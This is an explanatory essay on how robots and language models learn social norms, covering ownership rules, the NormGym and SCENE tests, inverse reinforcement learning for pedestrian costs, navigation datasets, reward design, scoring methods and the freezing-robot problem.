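A sanction is easiest to learn from when the person gives a reason. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018), a robot arm is clearing a table when someone stops it by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!" (Baxter is the robot model). The remark contains a claim of ownership, a ban on throwing away that object, and a hint of a general rule about other people's property.

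The robot stores rules in a simple logical form, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any". When somebody forbids an action that its rules allow, it looks for a new rule that forbids that action without forbidding things that people have permitted. When somebody permits an action that a rule forbids, it narrows the rule. It also estimates the probability that each person owns each object from the object's location, its colour and who last handled it. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet has an owner, it is 75% sure that it mustn't throw the wallet away, and it follows the rule if that probability is above a threshold that the user has set.

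A reprimand can therefore change the robot's beliefs about the rules or about the facts. Suppose the robot knows the rule about owned objects, and somebody forbids it to throw away a cup that it thought had no owner. Either the cup has an owner or there is another rule. By Bayes' rule, if no other known rule protects the cup, the robot should conclude that somebody owns it. The designers couldn't find a principled way to weigh the two explanations together, so they used a rule of thumb in which the robot looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the instructions it has received conflict with the rules it already has.

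An angry look at a delivery robot can likewise have two explanations. The robot may have misjudged the norm, or it may have the norm right but have mistaken two friends for strangers.

In a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners, the rules the robot learned were 99.5% accurate when it had instructions about every block and knew who owned what. With instructions about a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, accuracy was 76%, compared with 58% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When told to throw away everything it was allowed to, the learning robot made about 6 mistakes in 20, whereas a robot that learned nothing would have made 15.

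These results depend on a patient teacher who corrected every mistake truthfully and named the owner whenever ownership mattered. A user might do this for a household robot, but a bystander on a pavement has no reason to. The robot also learned only rules about its own actions, and it learned nothing from watching how people treated one another's belongings.

Language models have some ability to learn from less helpful reactions. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) put six models into simulated group chats with a hidden norm, where the other members reacted to any breach with a sanction. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down or changed its tone after 84.3% of sanctions, and the weakest model did so after 57.6%. Across the models, direct criticism worked 80.4% of the time and mocking imitation only 61.4%. That gap matters for a robot in the street, because people who disapprove of it seem at least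 as likely to joke about it as to explain the rule.

### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that it would be a mistake for a learner to save effort by looking only for norms with a purpose. They call a rule "important" if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit. A *silly rule*, such as a dress code, brings no such direct benefit, though the people who follow it may care about it deeply.

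The Awá are hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine using inverse reinforcement learning might learn arrow-making by inferring the men's practical aims, and it would then probably drop most of these practices as wasted effort. But one man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him and don't mix with him. Their reaction is the best evidence that the usual practices are rules.

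Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also explain why such rules might be useful to a group. In their model, people stay in a group only if they think that enough of the others will punish violations. They learn this by watching what happens when someone breaks a rule, and a silly rule lets them do so without anyone being hurt. In simulations, groups of 100 with many silly rules recovered better from a false alarm about enforcement, provided the rules were little burden to uphold. These groups also broke up sooner when enforcement really had collapsed, which was the right response. When silly rules were burdensome to uphold, the groups with the most of them fell apart quickly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the argument to agents that learn by trial and error.

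A robot therefore can't dismiss a pattern just because it seems pointless, but it also can't treat every pointless pattern as a rule, as language models often do. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the established models also had personal quirks that nobody enforced, and newcomers copied the quirks along with the rule. The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and gave the established models quirks that took up many words, such as writing a sonnet before each answer. Copying these quirks used up space that the newcomers needed to answer the question. Most newcomers copied them anyway, and their accuracy and compliance fell steeply. Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when they lose something by it.

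### NormGym

NormGym, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most direct test of whether current AI systems can infer an unfamiliar norm. It has 50 silly rules, chosen so that a model can't recall them from its training data. Twelve control access to places, for example by banning people from leaving by the left door. Eleven set procedures, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen prescribe the shape of a queue, and eleven allocate shared things, for example by assigning seats according to shirt colour.

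A newcomer enters a café, drawn as a grid, where there are five to nine other agents. It has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and 200 steps to learn the norm. Any agent that breaks the norm is marked for one step with a red X that everyone can see. At least one of the others ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. An agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 20 for each violation, so it never gains by breaking the norm. At every step the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is.

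Li and colleagues then test the newcomer with its final belief fixed, three times in the café and three times in a new place such as a bank or a library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A run counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes its errand without a violation. The table gives joint success in per cent. The results for the four families of norms come from the café tests.

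| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Queues | Allocation | All, café | All, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human run | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

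Four smaller open models scored 4% or less. The errands themselves were easy, and Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the rule rather than following it.

For the human figure of 88%, Li and colleagues count only the best result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but the models' results weren't selected this way, so the gap between Claude Opus 5's 55.3% and the human 88% probably overstates how far the model is behind a typical person.

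The models' stated beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It held this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and gave it up only after it was penalised itself. Every violation in NormGym gets an X at once, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the belief, although even 173 might mean little on a real street.

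The test's design may partly explain this. The models' written memory covered the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps when they were penalised, so it kept their own mistakes for longer than other agents' good behaviour. But the 173 moves came at about three per step, so around 30 of them would have been in memory at any time.

The models also inferred too many rules, much like Oldenburg and Tan's learner. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were spurious and another 29% restated the instructions. For one queue norm, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and no-go areas that didn't exist.

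Li and colleagues report a more encouraging result than Wynn and colleagues' findings about quirks. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant shared behaviour, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the new behaviour for the norm. These norms were already easy for the model, so the test shows that a strong model can ignore a distraction but not that it usually will.

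Extra training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from what other agents did.

They acknowledge that NormGym is simpler than real life. Its norms never change, its sanctions are public and immediate, and its other agents follow scripts. Real reactions are noisier, and a real place has many norms at once. Most of these simplifications should make the task easier, so a model that fails in the café is unlikely to do better on a real pavement if the norms are as strange. It may do better with familiar norms, which it can guess from what it already knows.

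No NormGym scores for newer models seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest evidence is in *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), which tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5, on learning from compliance alone. Each model read a group chat whose members followed an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word, and then wrote the next message. Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the chats without a hint and in 81.6% when told that a norm might be relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.2% with the hint, though one model from the same family had helped to select the chats and another judged the answers. Some models gained nothing from the hint, and one did worse with it. The test used only 38 chats, with norms that real groups might have, but the results suggest that some models can learn such norms from other people's compliance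 when told that one might be relevant.

A Bayesian learner makes good use of compliance, but it can only learn norms from a list that somebody gives it. A language model can suggest possible norms for almost any setting but is poor at weighing what it then observes. Oldenburg and Tan suggest using a language model to supply the Bayesian learner's starting beliefs. On a new street, the model could propose that people might object to a robot that drives between people who are talking or cuts into a queue. The Bayesian learner could then strengthen or weaken each belief as people walk by.

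## Training a robot to move acceptably among people

A robot that predicts people will object to being split up still has to choose a path several times a second. Engineers can build such predictions into its movement in several ways. The standard of good conduct may come from a programmer, the pedestrians on a street, or a person steering a robot by remote control.

### Costs set by hand

In the oldest method, a programmer sets a penalty for each thing the robot should avoid, for example a high one for touching a person and a lower one for coming within a metre. The robot then takes the path with the lowest total penalty. It doesn't learn from anyone, so the penalties reflect only what the programmer thinks people mind.

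The social force model uses a similar idea, but Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics*, developed it to describe how people walk. Each pedestrian accelerates as if one force pulled them towards their destination and others pushed them away from walls and other people:

acceleration = pull towards the destination + sum of the pushes from people and obstacles

*Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* explains that a social force represents a pedestrian's own motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, not a physical push.

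A robot can steer by the same equation, but it will handle other people's conversations badly. Suppose it heads for the middle of the gap between two people who are talking. They push it sideways equally hard in opposite directions, so those pushes cancel out. Both people also push it back as it approaches, but if the gap is wide enough, the pull of the destination is stronger and the robot drives between them.

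The social force model isn't especially safe either. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared planners in 500 simulated scenes where the pedestrians ignored the robot. A robot using the social force model reached its goal in 84% of the scenes and hit something or someone in 15%. With ORCA, a newer rule in which each agent picks a velocity that avoids collisions if the others do their share, the robot had collisions in only 2%. With either rule, it spent about 11% of its time within 1.2 metres of somebody. Researchers still use both rules widely, often to move the simulated pedestrians that other robots train among.

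A programmer could add a penalty for crossing the space between people who are talking, and motion planners have long included terms like this. But someone has to choose how large the penalty is. If it is too low, the robot will cut between people to save a few steps, and if it is too high, the robot will take unreasonably long detours.

### Learning what an intrusion costs

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates that number from the paths people choose. Pedestrians don't all take the same route in the same situation, so the usual version, called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, gives every path some probability and makes cheaper paths more likely:

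probability of a path ∝ exp(−cost of the path)

"Maximum entropy" means that the model matches the behaviour in the data and otherwise assumes as little as possible. Later papers on social navigation often credit the approach to Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, though others had already tried inverse reinforcement learning in simulated crowds. The 2016 model treats a walker's decision to go left or right separately from the small variations in the path that follows. This matters when a robot meets two people talking, because a model that averaged the routes around the left and the right would send it between them.

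Suppose that 80% of people on a street choose a 12-metre detour over a 10-metre path through a conversation, and that each metre of walking costs 0.5. The detour costs 12 × 0.5 = 6. The direct path costs 10 × 0.5 = 5, plus an unknown amount for the intrusion. People choose the detour four times as often as the direct path (80 ÷ 20), so:

exp(−6) ÷ exp(−(5 + intrusion)) = 4

Taking logarithms gives intrusion − 1 = ln 4, or about 1.39. The penalty for the intrusion is therefore about 2.39, the same as for 4.8 metres of walking.

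The robot can then apply this cost to other detours. If the way round were 16 metres instead of 12, the model predicts that only 35% of people would take it. A robot that always chose the lowest-cost path would go round whenever the detour added less than 4.8 metres and would drive through otherwise. A robot that chose each path as often as people do would drive through one conversation in five on the original street, which few operators would want.

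The cost per metre must also be estimated from data. At a cost of 0.5 per metre, 73% of people would choose a 10-metre path over a 12-metre one when nobody was in the way. If walkers were more consistent and the cost were 1 per metre, the same 80% figure would imply an intrusion cost of 3.39, equivalent to only 3.4 metres of walking.

In the San Diego experiments by Terwilliger and colleagues, the odds of a pedestrian walking between two women who stood face to face were 0.016 times those for an empty path. In this model, that is an added penalty of −ln(0.016), or about 4.1, equal to about 8 metres of walking if each metre again adds 0.5. An earlier experiment there found that the odds of walking between two women were 2.12 times those for two men, so a learner that fitted separate penalties would give walking between women a penalty 0.75 lower than walking between men. The method fits both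 numbers equally well and gives no way to tell which of them people would defend as a norm.

The estimate also includes practical reasons for avoiding the gap, such as a puddle, unless the learner's description of the scene covers them. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, used a neural network to learn a more complicated reward than a weighted list of features could express. Such a network can capture patterns no engineer thought to list, but it doesn't produce a single figure, like 2.39, that a city official could question.

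Fahad and colleagues took their "expert demonstrations" from a large open dataset of pedestrians in an uncontrolled setting. The term is standard in machine learning, but the pedestrians were just walking somewhere. Their behavior also reflects how people treat other people, so a cost function learned from it may assign penalties that are too high or too low for a machine.

### Copying people who steer robots

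Inverse reinforcement learning is slow because the learner must recompute the best behaviour each time it revises its estimate of the reward function. Imitation learning does not estimate a reward function. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict a demonstrator's next action from sensor data.

Small mistakes build up, as Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*. If the robot drifts 20 centimetres towards a queue, it may be in a position that no demonstrator was in. Its next prediction is then likely to be worse, which takes it further from its training examples. They train their model on whole trajectories instead of single steps, and have it predict both how the crowd will move and where the robot should go.

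Many demonstrations come from people driving robots, because the recordings then match what a robot's own sensors detect. For SCAND, a well-known 2022 collection, people drove robots through public places for long stretches. The ACME dataset, which Marpally and colleagues described in a July 2026 preprint and plan to release publicly, is about four times as long, with 29.35 hours of recordings from robots and 43.5 hours from overhead cameras. It covers eight sites in five countries, but seven are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum, so differences between countries in the data are mostly differences between students.

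The drivers followed written guidelines. They chose a destination before each run and, where they could, stayed as far from the robot as was safe, so that pedestrians would think it was driving itself. They also marked stretches of the recording to throw away, for example when a pedestrian came over to talk to them. This makes the paths cleaner, but it would also remove a bystander who walked over to complain.

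At three sites, the robot was shaped like a suitcase and a person walked with it, holding its handle. These sites supplied 10.4 of the 29.35 hours of data. Marpally and colleagues think that pedestrians there responded mainly to the person, so more than a third of the data may show how people react to someone with luggage rather than to a robot.

The data from two of these sites, both in Japan, also records each time the person holding the robot said "Excuse me". Sometimes they had made someone change course. At other times they had cut between people who were interacting, which they considered reasonable in a dense crowd. A model trained only on their paths would learn to cut through such groups without apologising. A model also trained on when they spoke could learn to apologise, but bystanders may not accept an apology from a loudspeaker as they would from a person.

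Marpally and colleagues tested two existing navigation models, ViNT and NoMaD, on ACME and two older datasets. MuSoHu, the third dataset, records people walking. The table shows the average distance in metres between the end of a model's predicted path and the place the demonstrator reached.

| Model | SCAND | ACME | MuSoHu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| NoMaD | 0.79 | 1.44 | 1.53 |

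Both models had trained on SCAND, so comparing their errors on SCAND and ACME isn't a fair test of which is harder. Their errors on MuSoHu were about as large as on ACME, which suggests that much of the difference comes from having trained on SCAND.

Many robots plan their paths using programs that predict where pedestrians will go, and these programs provide better evidence that ACME is difficult. Marpally and colleagues trained five of them on older recordings and tested them on ACME's overhead tracks. The most recent, MoFlow, made 20 guesses about where each person would be 4.8 seconds later, and only the best guess counted. Its average error was 0.41 metres on the older recordings and 1.06 metres for people moving in ACME, an error that can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the robot.

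The overhead tracks also provide a check on the passing-side convention, which Marpally and colleagues first present as common knowledge. People in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly passed on the right. People in Japan and Singapore tended to pass on the left, but less consistently, especially in narrow corridors. In crowds, they often followed closely behind one another in lanes. A robot that always kept left in Tokyo would therefore follow a weaker rule than one that always kept right in Bonn.

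### Trial and error in simulated crowds

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions and learns which ones earn the highest score. Its early attempts are bad and, as Kartal and colleagues point out, could hurt people nearby, so training usually takes place in simulation. There, the robot learns from the rules that move the simulated pedestrians and from the reward function its designers wrote. Real bystanders contribute only if the designers put measurements of people into the reward.

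In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) built a reward from Hall's zones. Each of 15 simulated people is surrounded by a field whose value is highest close up and falls with distance. The program adds the fields together and averages the total over the robot's surroundings. The robot loses points when this average rises and gains points when it falls.

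The researchers added the reward to two existing learning methods. With one of these methods, in a simulated corridor, the robot's average closest distance to a person rose from 16 to 67 centimetres, and the share of time it spent within 45 centimetres of someone fell from 10.9% to 5.5%. Trips took about a second longer. But 23% of runs still ended in a collision, compared with 27% without the reward.

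The reward is weaker than it looks because it depends on changes. A robot that drives between two people loses points on the way in and gets nearly all of them back on the way out. Only a small net penalty remains, because the method discounts later points by 1% per step. The reward can still help the robot learn because it gives feedback at every step, and the results show that it did. Soualhi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward encourages good behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

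The fields also ignore which way people are facing, so the robot is penalized as much for being near two people standing back to back as for being near two people in conversation. Soualhi and colleagues tried fields that pointed in the direction each person was moving, but the robot then spent more time close to people, probably because the signal was harder to learn from. They chose the reward based on how well a robot could learn from it rather than how well it matched what people feel.

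Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, took their reward from psychological experiments that measured how people steer around each other. Their formula multiplies the influence of the moving agent by that of the person it passes, and divides by the square of the distance:

discomfort = (agent's influence × person's influence) ÷ distance²

A person's influence is greatest in the direction they face. With the published numbers, discomfort is 40 to 50% higher in front of someone than at the same distance behind them, so the agent learns to pass behind. In 42 test scenes with one person, it passed in front 5 times, compared with 23 when the researchers removed the part of the formula that depends on direction.

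By contrast, people in the Dutch experiments by Neggers and colleagues were more comfortable when a robot passed in front of them. Both findings may be correct for their own settings. Crossing in front of someone can block what they are looking at, while a machine humming behind them may be alarming. But an engineer who uses one laboratory's formula may train a robot to do what the other laboratory's participants disliked.

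Sometimes the designers write the norm themselves. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) trained a robot whose ankle-height laser sensor detects people only as pairs of moving legs. They reward the robot for yielding, defined as stopping and waiting when someone is close, and also score the finished robot on how well it yields. The simulated pedestrians follow a version of the social force model. Training takes less than an hour on one consumer graphics card, after which the robot can drive in a real building without further training. But a robot could score well on yielding by stopping short of people, which people in the *Look Further* pilot generally liked least, or by waiting at the foot of a ramp, which can trap a wheelchair user.

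Schaible and colleagues let an operator adjust how the robot behaves around people after training. Their planner has four settings, each running from −1 to +1, for how much room it leaves, which side it passes on, how readily it yields and how strongly it avoids splitting groups. It learned by imitating another program that weighed hand-written penalties for all four, so the people who wrote the penalties still decided what counted as polite.

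At the neutral setting, the robot had no collisions in 500 simulated scenes, but it spent 18% of its time in the space between people who were walking together. Turning the group setting up to its maximum reduced this to 7.5%. Turning up the personal-space setting instead reduced it to zero, but 5% of runs then ended before the robot arrived. The demonstrator the robot learned from spent only 1% of its time between people walking together, but it ran out of time in 26% of scenes. Schaible and colleagues explain that their model receives no direct information about who belongs to a group and has to infer it from how people move.

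### SocialNav and vision-language models

Cost fields and laser scans contain no information about what people are doing. A *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and answers in text, may already recognise a queue or a pedestrian crossing from its training. Developers can prompt such a model for how a robot should behave in the scene in front of it, then score possible movements against the answer. The model's answers reflect the writing and pictures it was trained on, and perhaps also the wording of the question.

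*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) describes a more ambitious system. It joins a small vision-language model to a second network that turns the model's internal representation of the scene into a path. The system was trained on about 7 million samples from very different sources.

| Training material | Samples | Source of the behaviour or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Paths reconstructed from online videos of cities | 2 million | People who filmed as they moved about |
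| Paths in simulated places | 1.7 million | A program that found short routes along marked walkways |
| Recordings from real robots, including SCAND | 340,000 | Human drivers and existing robot software |
| Images with walkable areas outlined | 1.2 million | Human annotators |
| Written reasons for movements | 825,000 | A larger vision-language model |
| General questions about images | 1 million | Existing datasets |

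The system learns from the videos by copying the path of the person holding the camera. Its training treats passers-by as background and includes no information about whether they minded.

A final stage of reinforcement learning adds what Guo and colleagues call a social reward. It compares the robot's path with a model path by how far each stays from areas where the robot shouldn't walk, such as traffic lanes, flower beds and ornamental lawns. The reward has no term for distance from people, or for conversations and queues.

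The compliance scores have the same limitation. The main score for a successful run is the share of the distance the robot travelled on ground annotators had marked as acceptable. A second score uses time instead of distance. Indoors, the annotators' rules count all floor without an obstacle as acceptable. A robot could therefore drive between people in every conversation in an office and still score 100%. It could also collide twice, because a run counts as successful if the robot gets within three metres of its goal with fewer than three collisions.

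SocialNav's compliance score for distance was 82.5%, compared with 36.1% for CityWalker, the next best system. Failed runs score zero, so these scores also depend on how often each system reached its goal, which was 86.1% of runs for SocialNav and 47.8% for CityWalker. Dividing each compliance score by the success rate gives the average for successful runs alone, about 96% for SocialNav and 76% for CityWalker. SocialNav is still clearly better at staying on walkways, but more than half of the 46-point gap arises because it reached the goal more often.

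Staying on walkways is still worth learning, because a robot on a cycle lane is dangerous and people may well resent one that drives across a flower bed. The social reward also had a large effect, since compliance was only 61.4% without it. But these rules are mostly visible in the layout of a street, and many of them are laws. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their reward relies on hand-written rules and suggest extending it to conventions that depend on context.

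They also tested the system on a four-legged robot at a street crossing, in an office park and in a shopping mall. It succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, compared with 37 for CityWalker. They reported only whether the robot succeeded, not what the people around it thought of it.

### How researchers score a robot's manners

Many researchers start from a framework by Francis and colleagues (2025), which sets out eight principles for judging social navigation. They include safety, comfort, movement that people can interpret, and behaviour that suits the context. Marpally and colleagues cite the last of these as a reason to record in several countries. The principles are a good guide to what a test should cover, but researchers still have to decide how to measure each one. They often use distance as a measure of comfort because a simulator can calculate it. A team can therefore follow the framework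 without finding out whether anyone felt comfortable.

Another approach compares the robot's path with an expert's. One measure is the largest gap between the two paths, and another is the angle between the directions the robot and the expert would move. Guo and colleagues found that SocialNav's worst error in direction averaged 10.2 degrees across six kinds of situation, compared with 15.2 for CityWalker, and concluded that SocialNav was closer to human walking norms.

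This conclusion goes too far. An error of 10 degrees over five metres puts a robot almost 90 centimetres to one side, which can be enough to send it between two people instead of past them. A robot that passes a group on the left when the expert went right also gets a bad score, even if nobody in the group would have cared. And the expert isn't always a good example, as the drivers in Japan who cut through conversations show. A test like this uses recordings of people reacting to the expert's path, so it can't measure how they would have reacted to the robot's.

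Marpally and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary path planner shows another weakness. The planner had no model of social norms, but its paths were about as close to the human drivers' paths in ACME as in the older datasets. In ACME, it failed to find a path at least twice as often per minute, mainly because a pedestrian was standing on the test's chosen goal. These failures reflect how crowded ACME is rather than whether the planner moved in a socially acceptable way.

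Simulated crowds let the robot act and can repeat the same scene hundreds of times. But simulated pedestrians never disapprove, and they have no conversations to interrupt unless somebody programs those in. In the tests of both SocialNav and SoGuDiff, they also ignored the robot, whereas real people adjust to it, like the many pedestrians in Flagstaff who swerved. This makes the test harder in one way, because the robot has to do all the avoiding. But the test can't measure how much work the robot makes for other people, such as the mother in the airport who had to pull her child out of its way.

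Scoring details can also hide poor behaviour. Soualhi and colleagues calculate their social measures only for successful runs, because a collision cuts a run short and distorts the averages. That is reasonable, but it means that the worst encounters don't affect the score for keeping a polite distance. They also define the personal zone as the area within 45 centimetres of a person, which Hall called the intimate zone, so a robot that passed everyone at half a metre would get a perfect distance score.

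People near the robot can judge things that none of these measures cover. Kou and colleagues asked 30 students and staff, aged 18 to 29, to stand among people in a virtual reality scene while a moving agent passed them. The agent followed paths from either the researchers' new system or one of two older rule-based planners. Participants rated each path from 1 to 5, and the new system averaged 4.21, 1.12 points higher than the better of the older planners. Some scenes included a group of three people, so the ratings cover cases where the agent might have cut through a group.

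This test comes closest to a bystander's point of view, but the participants had agreed to take part and had nothing else to do. They stood still, so they couldn't show whether they would have stepped aside. The rating scale also mixed courtesy with efficiency, and its top score was for a path that was both considerate and "highly rational". Someone who is trying to have a conversation may not care how efficient the robot is. A rating of one's own comfort also doesn't show whether other people would think the robot had done something wrong, and that shared judgment is what makes an expectation a norm.

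Before the agent moved, the participants also learned where it would start and finish. A bystander on a pavement doesn't know where a robot is going, and some people in the Dutch experiments said this was why they were uncomfortable.

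## Acting before the norm is known

A robot that has just arrived on a street has to act before it has learned the norms there, because even standing still affects the people around it. A robot that stops in a doorway, or right in front of someone walking behind it, can annoy people as much as one that drives between people who are talking.

### Why a cautious robot freezes

The freezing robot problem, mentioned earlier as a side effect of keeping a fixed distance from everyone, has a deeper cause. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) explains that once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes a needless detour, even though a person would usually have got through.

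A typical planner first predicts where each pedestrian will go, as if the robot weren't there. It then looks for the path with the lowest expected cost, which Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, defines roughly as follows:

expected cost of a path = sum over possible crowd movements of (probability of the movement × cost of the path if it happens)

The planner favours short paths and penalises hitting anyone. One difficulty is that its predictions get less precise further into the future. It may predict a woman's position half a second ahead to within a few centimetres, but in five seconds she could be anywhere in an area several metres across. With a dozen people, these areas merge and cover the whole floor. Many engineers therefore tried to make the predictions more precise, which helps when the crowd is sparse.

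Trautman shows that even perfect predictions would not be enough. If two friends walking abreast take up the middle 1.2 metres of a pavement 2.4 metres wide, they leave 0.6 metres on each side. A robot half a metre wide needs 0.8 metres to pass with 0.3 metres of clearance, so it has no path, even if it knows exactly where they would walk. More pedestrians take up more of the space, so the best remaining path keeps getting worse. In a run in a university cafeteria, a robot that ignored people's reactions swung so wide to make way for them that it hit a wall.

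The planner wrongly assumes that the friends would keep walking as if the pavement were empty. If they moved 20 centimetres to one side, as most people would for another pedestrian, the robot would have the 0.8 metres it needs.

### Counting on people to make room

Trautman considers two ways to include people's reactions. In the first, the planner picks a path for the robot and predicts that everybody else will give way. He rejects this because the robot would be "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous.

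In the second, which he recommends, the planner treats the robot as one more walker and predicts everyone's paths together. It starts with a separate prediction for each walker, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

factor = 1 − α × exp(−d² ÷ 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two walkers, h sets how much room people normally leave, and α sets how strongly the model rules out close passes. If α is 0.99 and h is 0.4 metres, two walkers 20 centimetres apart get a factor of about 0.13, and two a metre apart get about 0.96. Near-collisions therefore become unlikely, and combinations in which everyone shifts a little become more likely. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, observes what people do and recalculates. If the two friends don't move over, the new observations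 outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot has to find another way.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested robot navigation in a cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot had to cross six metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Over about three months, the team completed 488 runs with several planners and a human driver. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as the driver. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one.

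The result is strong evidence for modelling people's reactions, although the setting helped. Signs at the doors warned people about the robot, and an operator stayed within a few metres of it. Diners could also hardly see the first version of the robot when the room was crowded, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. People can only make room for a robot they have noticed, so the result may not carry over to delivery robots, many of which are knee-high.

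Later methods still depend on people's help. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from places where it might freeze and get in pedestrians' way. The method makes freezing less common, but its designers concede that they can't prevent it entirely unless people cooperate.

Cooperation also doesn't solve the problem of the two people talking. A joint model might correctly predict that they would step back if the robot drove at the gap between them, and so treat the gap as usable. The robot would still break the norm by driving between them.

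### When stopping confuses people

Stopping may not be a safe default for a robot that isn't sure what to do, because drivers and pedestrians communicate by moving and stopping. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, explains that road users combine these movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. A driver who slows down before a junction may be offering to let someone else go first. According to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), which describes Brown's continuing research, computers still struggle with this kind of interaction.

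Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen call one result the *halting problem*, in which a self-driving car stops and nobody can tell why, or whether it is giving way. In the earlier study, as Brown and colleagues summarise it, some cars seemed to be waiting for another driver but started to move just as that driver did. Both might then stop again because it was unclear who should go. There may have been a good reason in the car's software for every stop and start, but to the other driver the car seems to keep offering to give way and then withdrawing the offer.

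The study used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). This was enough to show how a stand-off develops, but videos that the public chose to post can't show how often one happens.

Pedestrians who cross in front of a robotaxi must also interpret its movements, and they are more exposed than other drivers. Research on these crossings has often focused on the decision to step off the kerb. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) instead follows people's movements from moment to moment as they cross. A false start by the car is most dangerous at that stage, because the pedestrian can no longer wait at the kerb. Such data can show whether people slow down when a car edges forward, but not whether they had taken its earlier stop as an offer to let them cross.

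A delivery robot that stops suddenly may endanger people walking behind it. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a pedestrian following a delivery robot and matching its speed. When the robot reached some markings on the ground, it braked so hard that its back wheels left the pavement. The pedestrian stopped just in time, with one arm out for balance. Nobody could have predicted the stop, because there was no visible obstacle. The robot's obstacle-avoidance routines had apparently made it an obstacle itself.

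A better model of the crowd can help a frozen robot find a path, but it won't help people understand a robot that keeps halting and restarting. That robot should slow down early, stop where others can get past, and stay stopped long enough for them to go.

### Choosing a side early

A robot can also prevent a stand-off by showing early which way it will pass. Researchers call motion *legible* if someone watching can quickly and confidently tell what the robot intends. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested this in a two-metre-wide hallway built in a laboratory.

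Their planners choose movements partly by estimating what a pedestrian would infer from them:

probability that the pedestrian infers a side ∝ exp(−cost of the robot's path for that side ÷ λ)

A path has a low cost for a side if it is a sensible way to pass on that side. A higher λ means a less attentive pedestrian. If the robot's path so far has a cost of 1 for passing on the left and 2 for passing on the right, an attentive pedestrian with a λ of 0.5 would be 88% sure that the robot will pass on the left, while a distracted one with a λ of 2 would be only 62% sure. The robot can make its intention to pass on the left more obvious by moving further left or by moving over sooner.

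Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway to put stickers on boards at each end, while a slow robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. One only avoided collisions, and another made its destination obvious by driving more or less straight down the hallway. A third signalled a passing side that the researchers had assigned at random. The last two adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer, and one of these, Social Momentum, reinforced whichever way of passing was already emerging.

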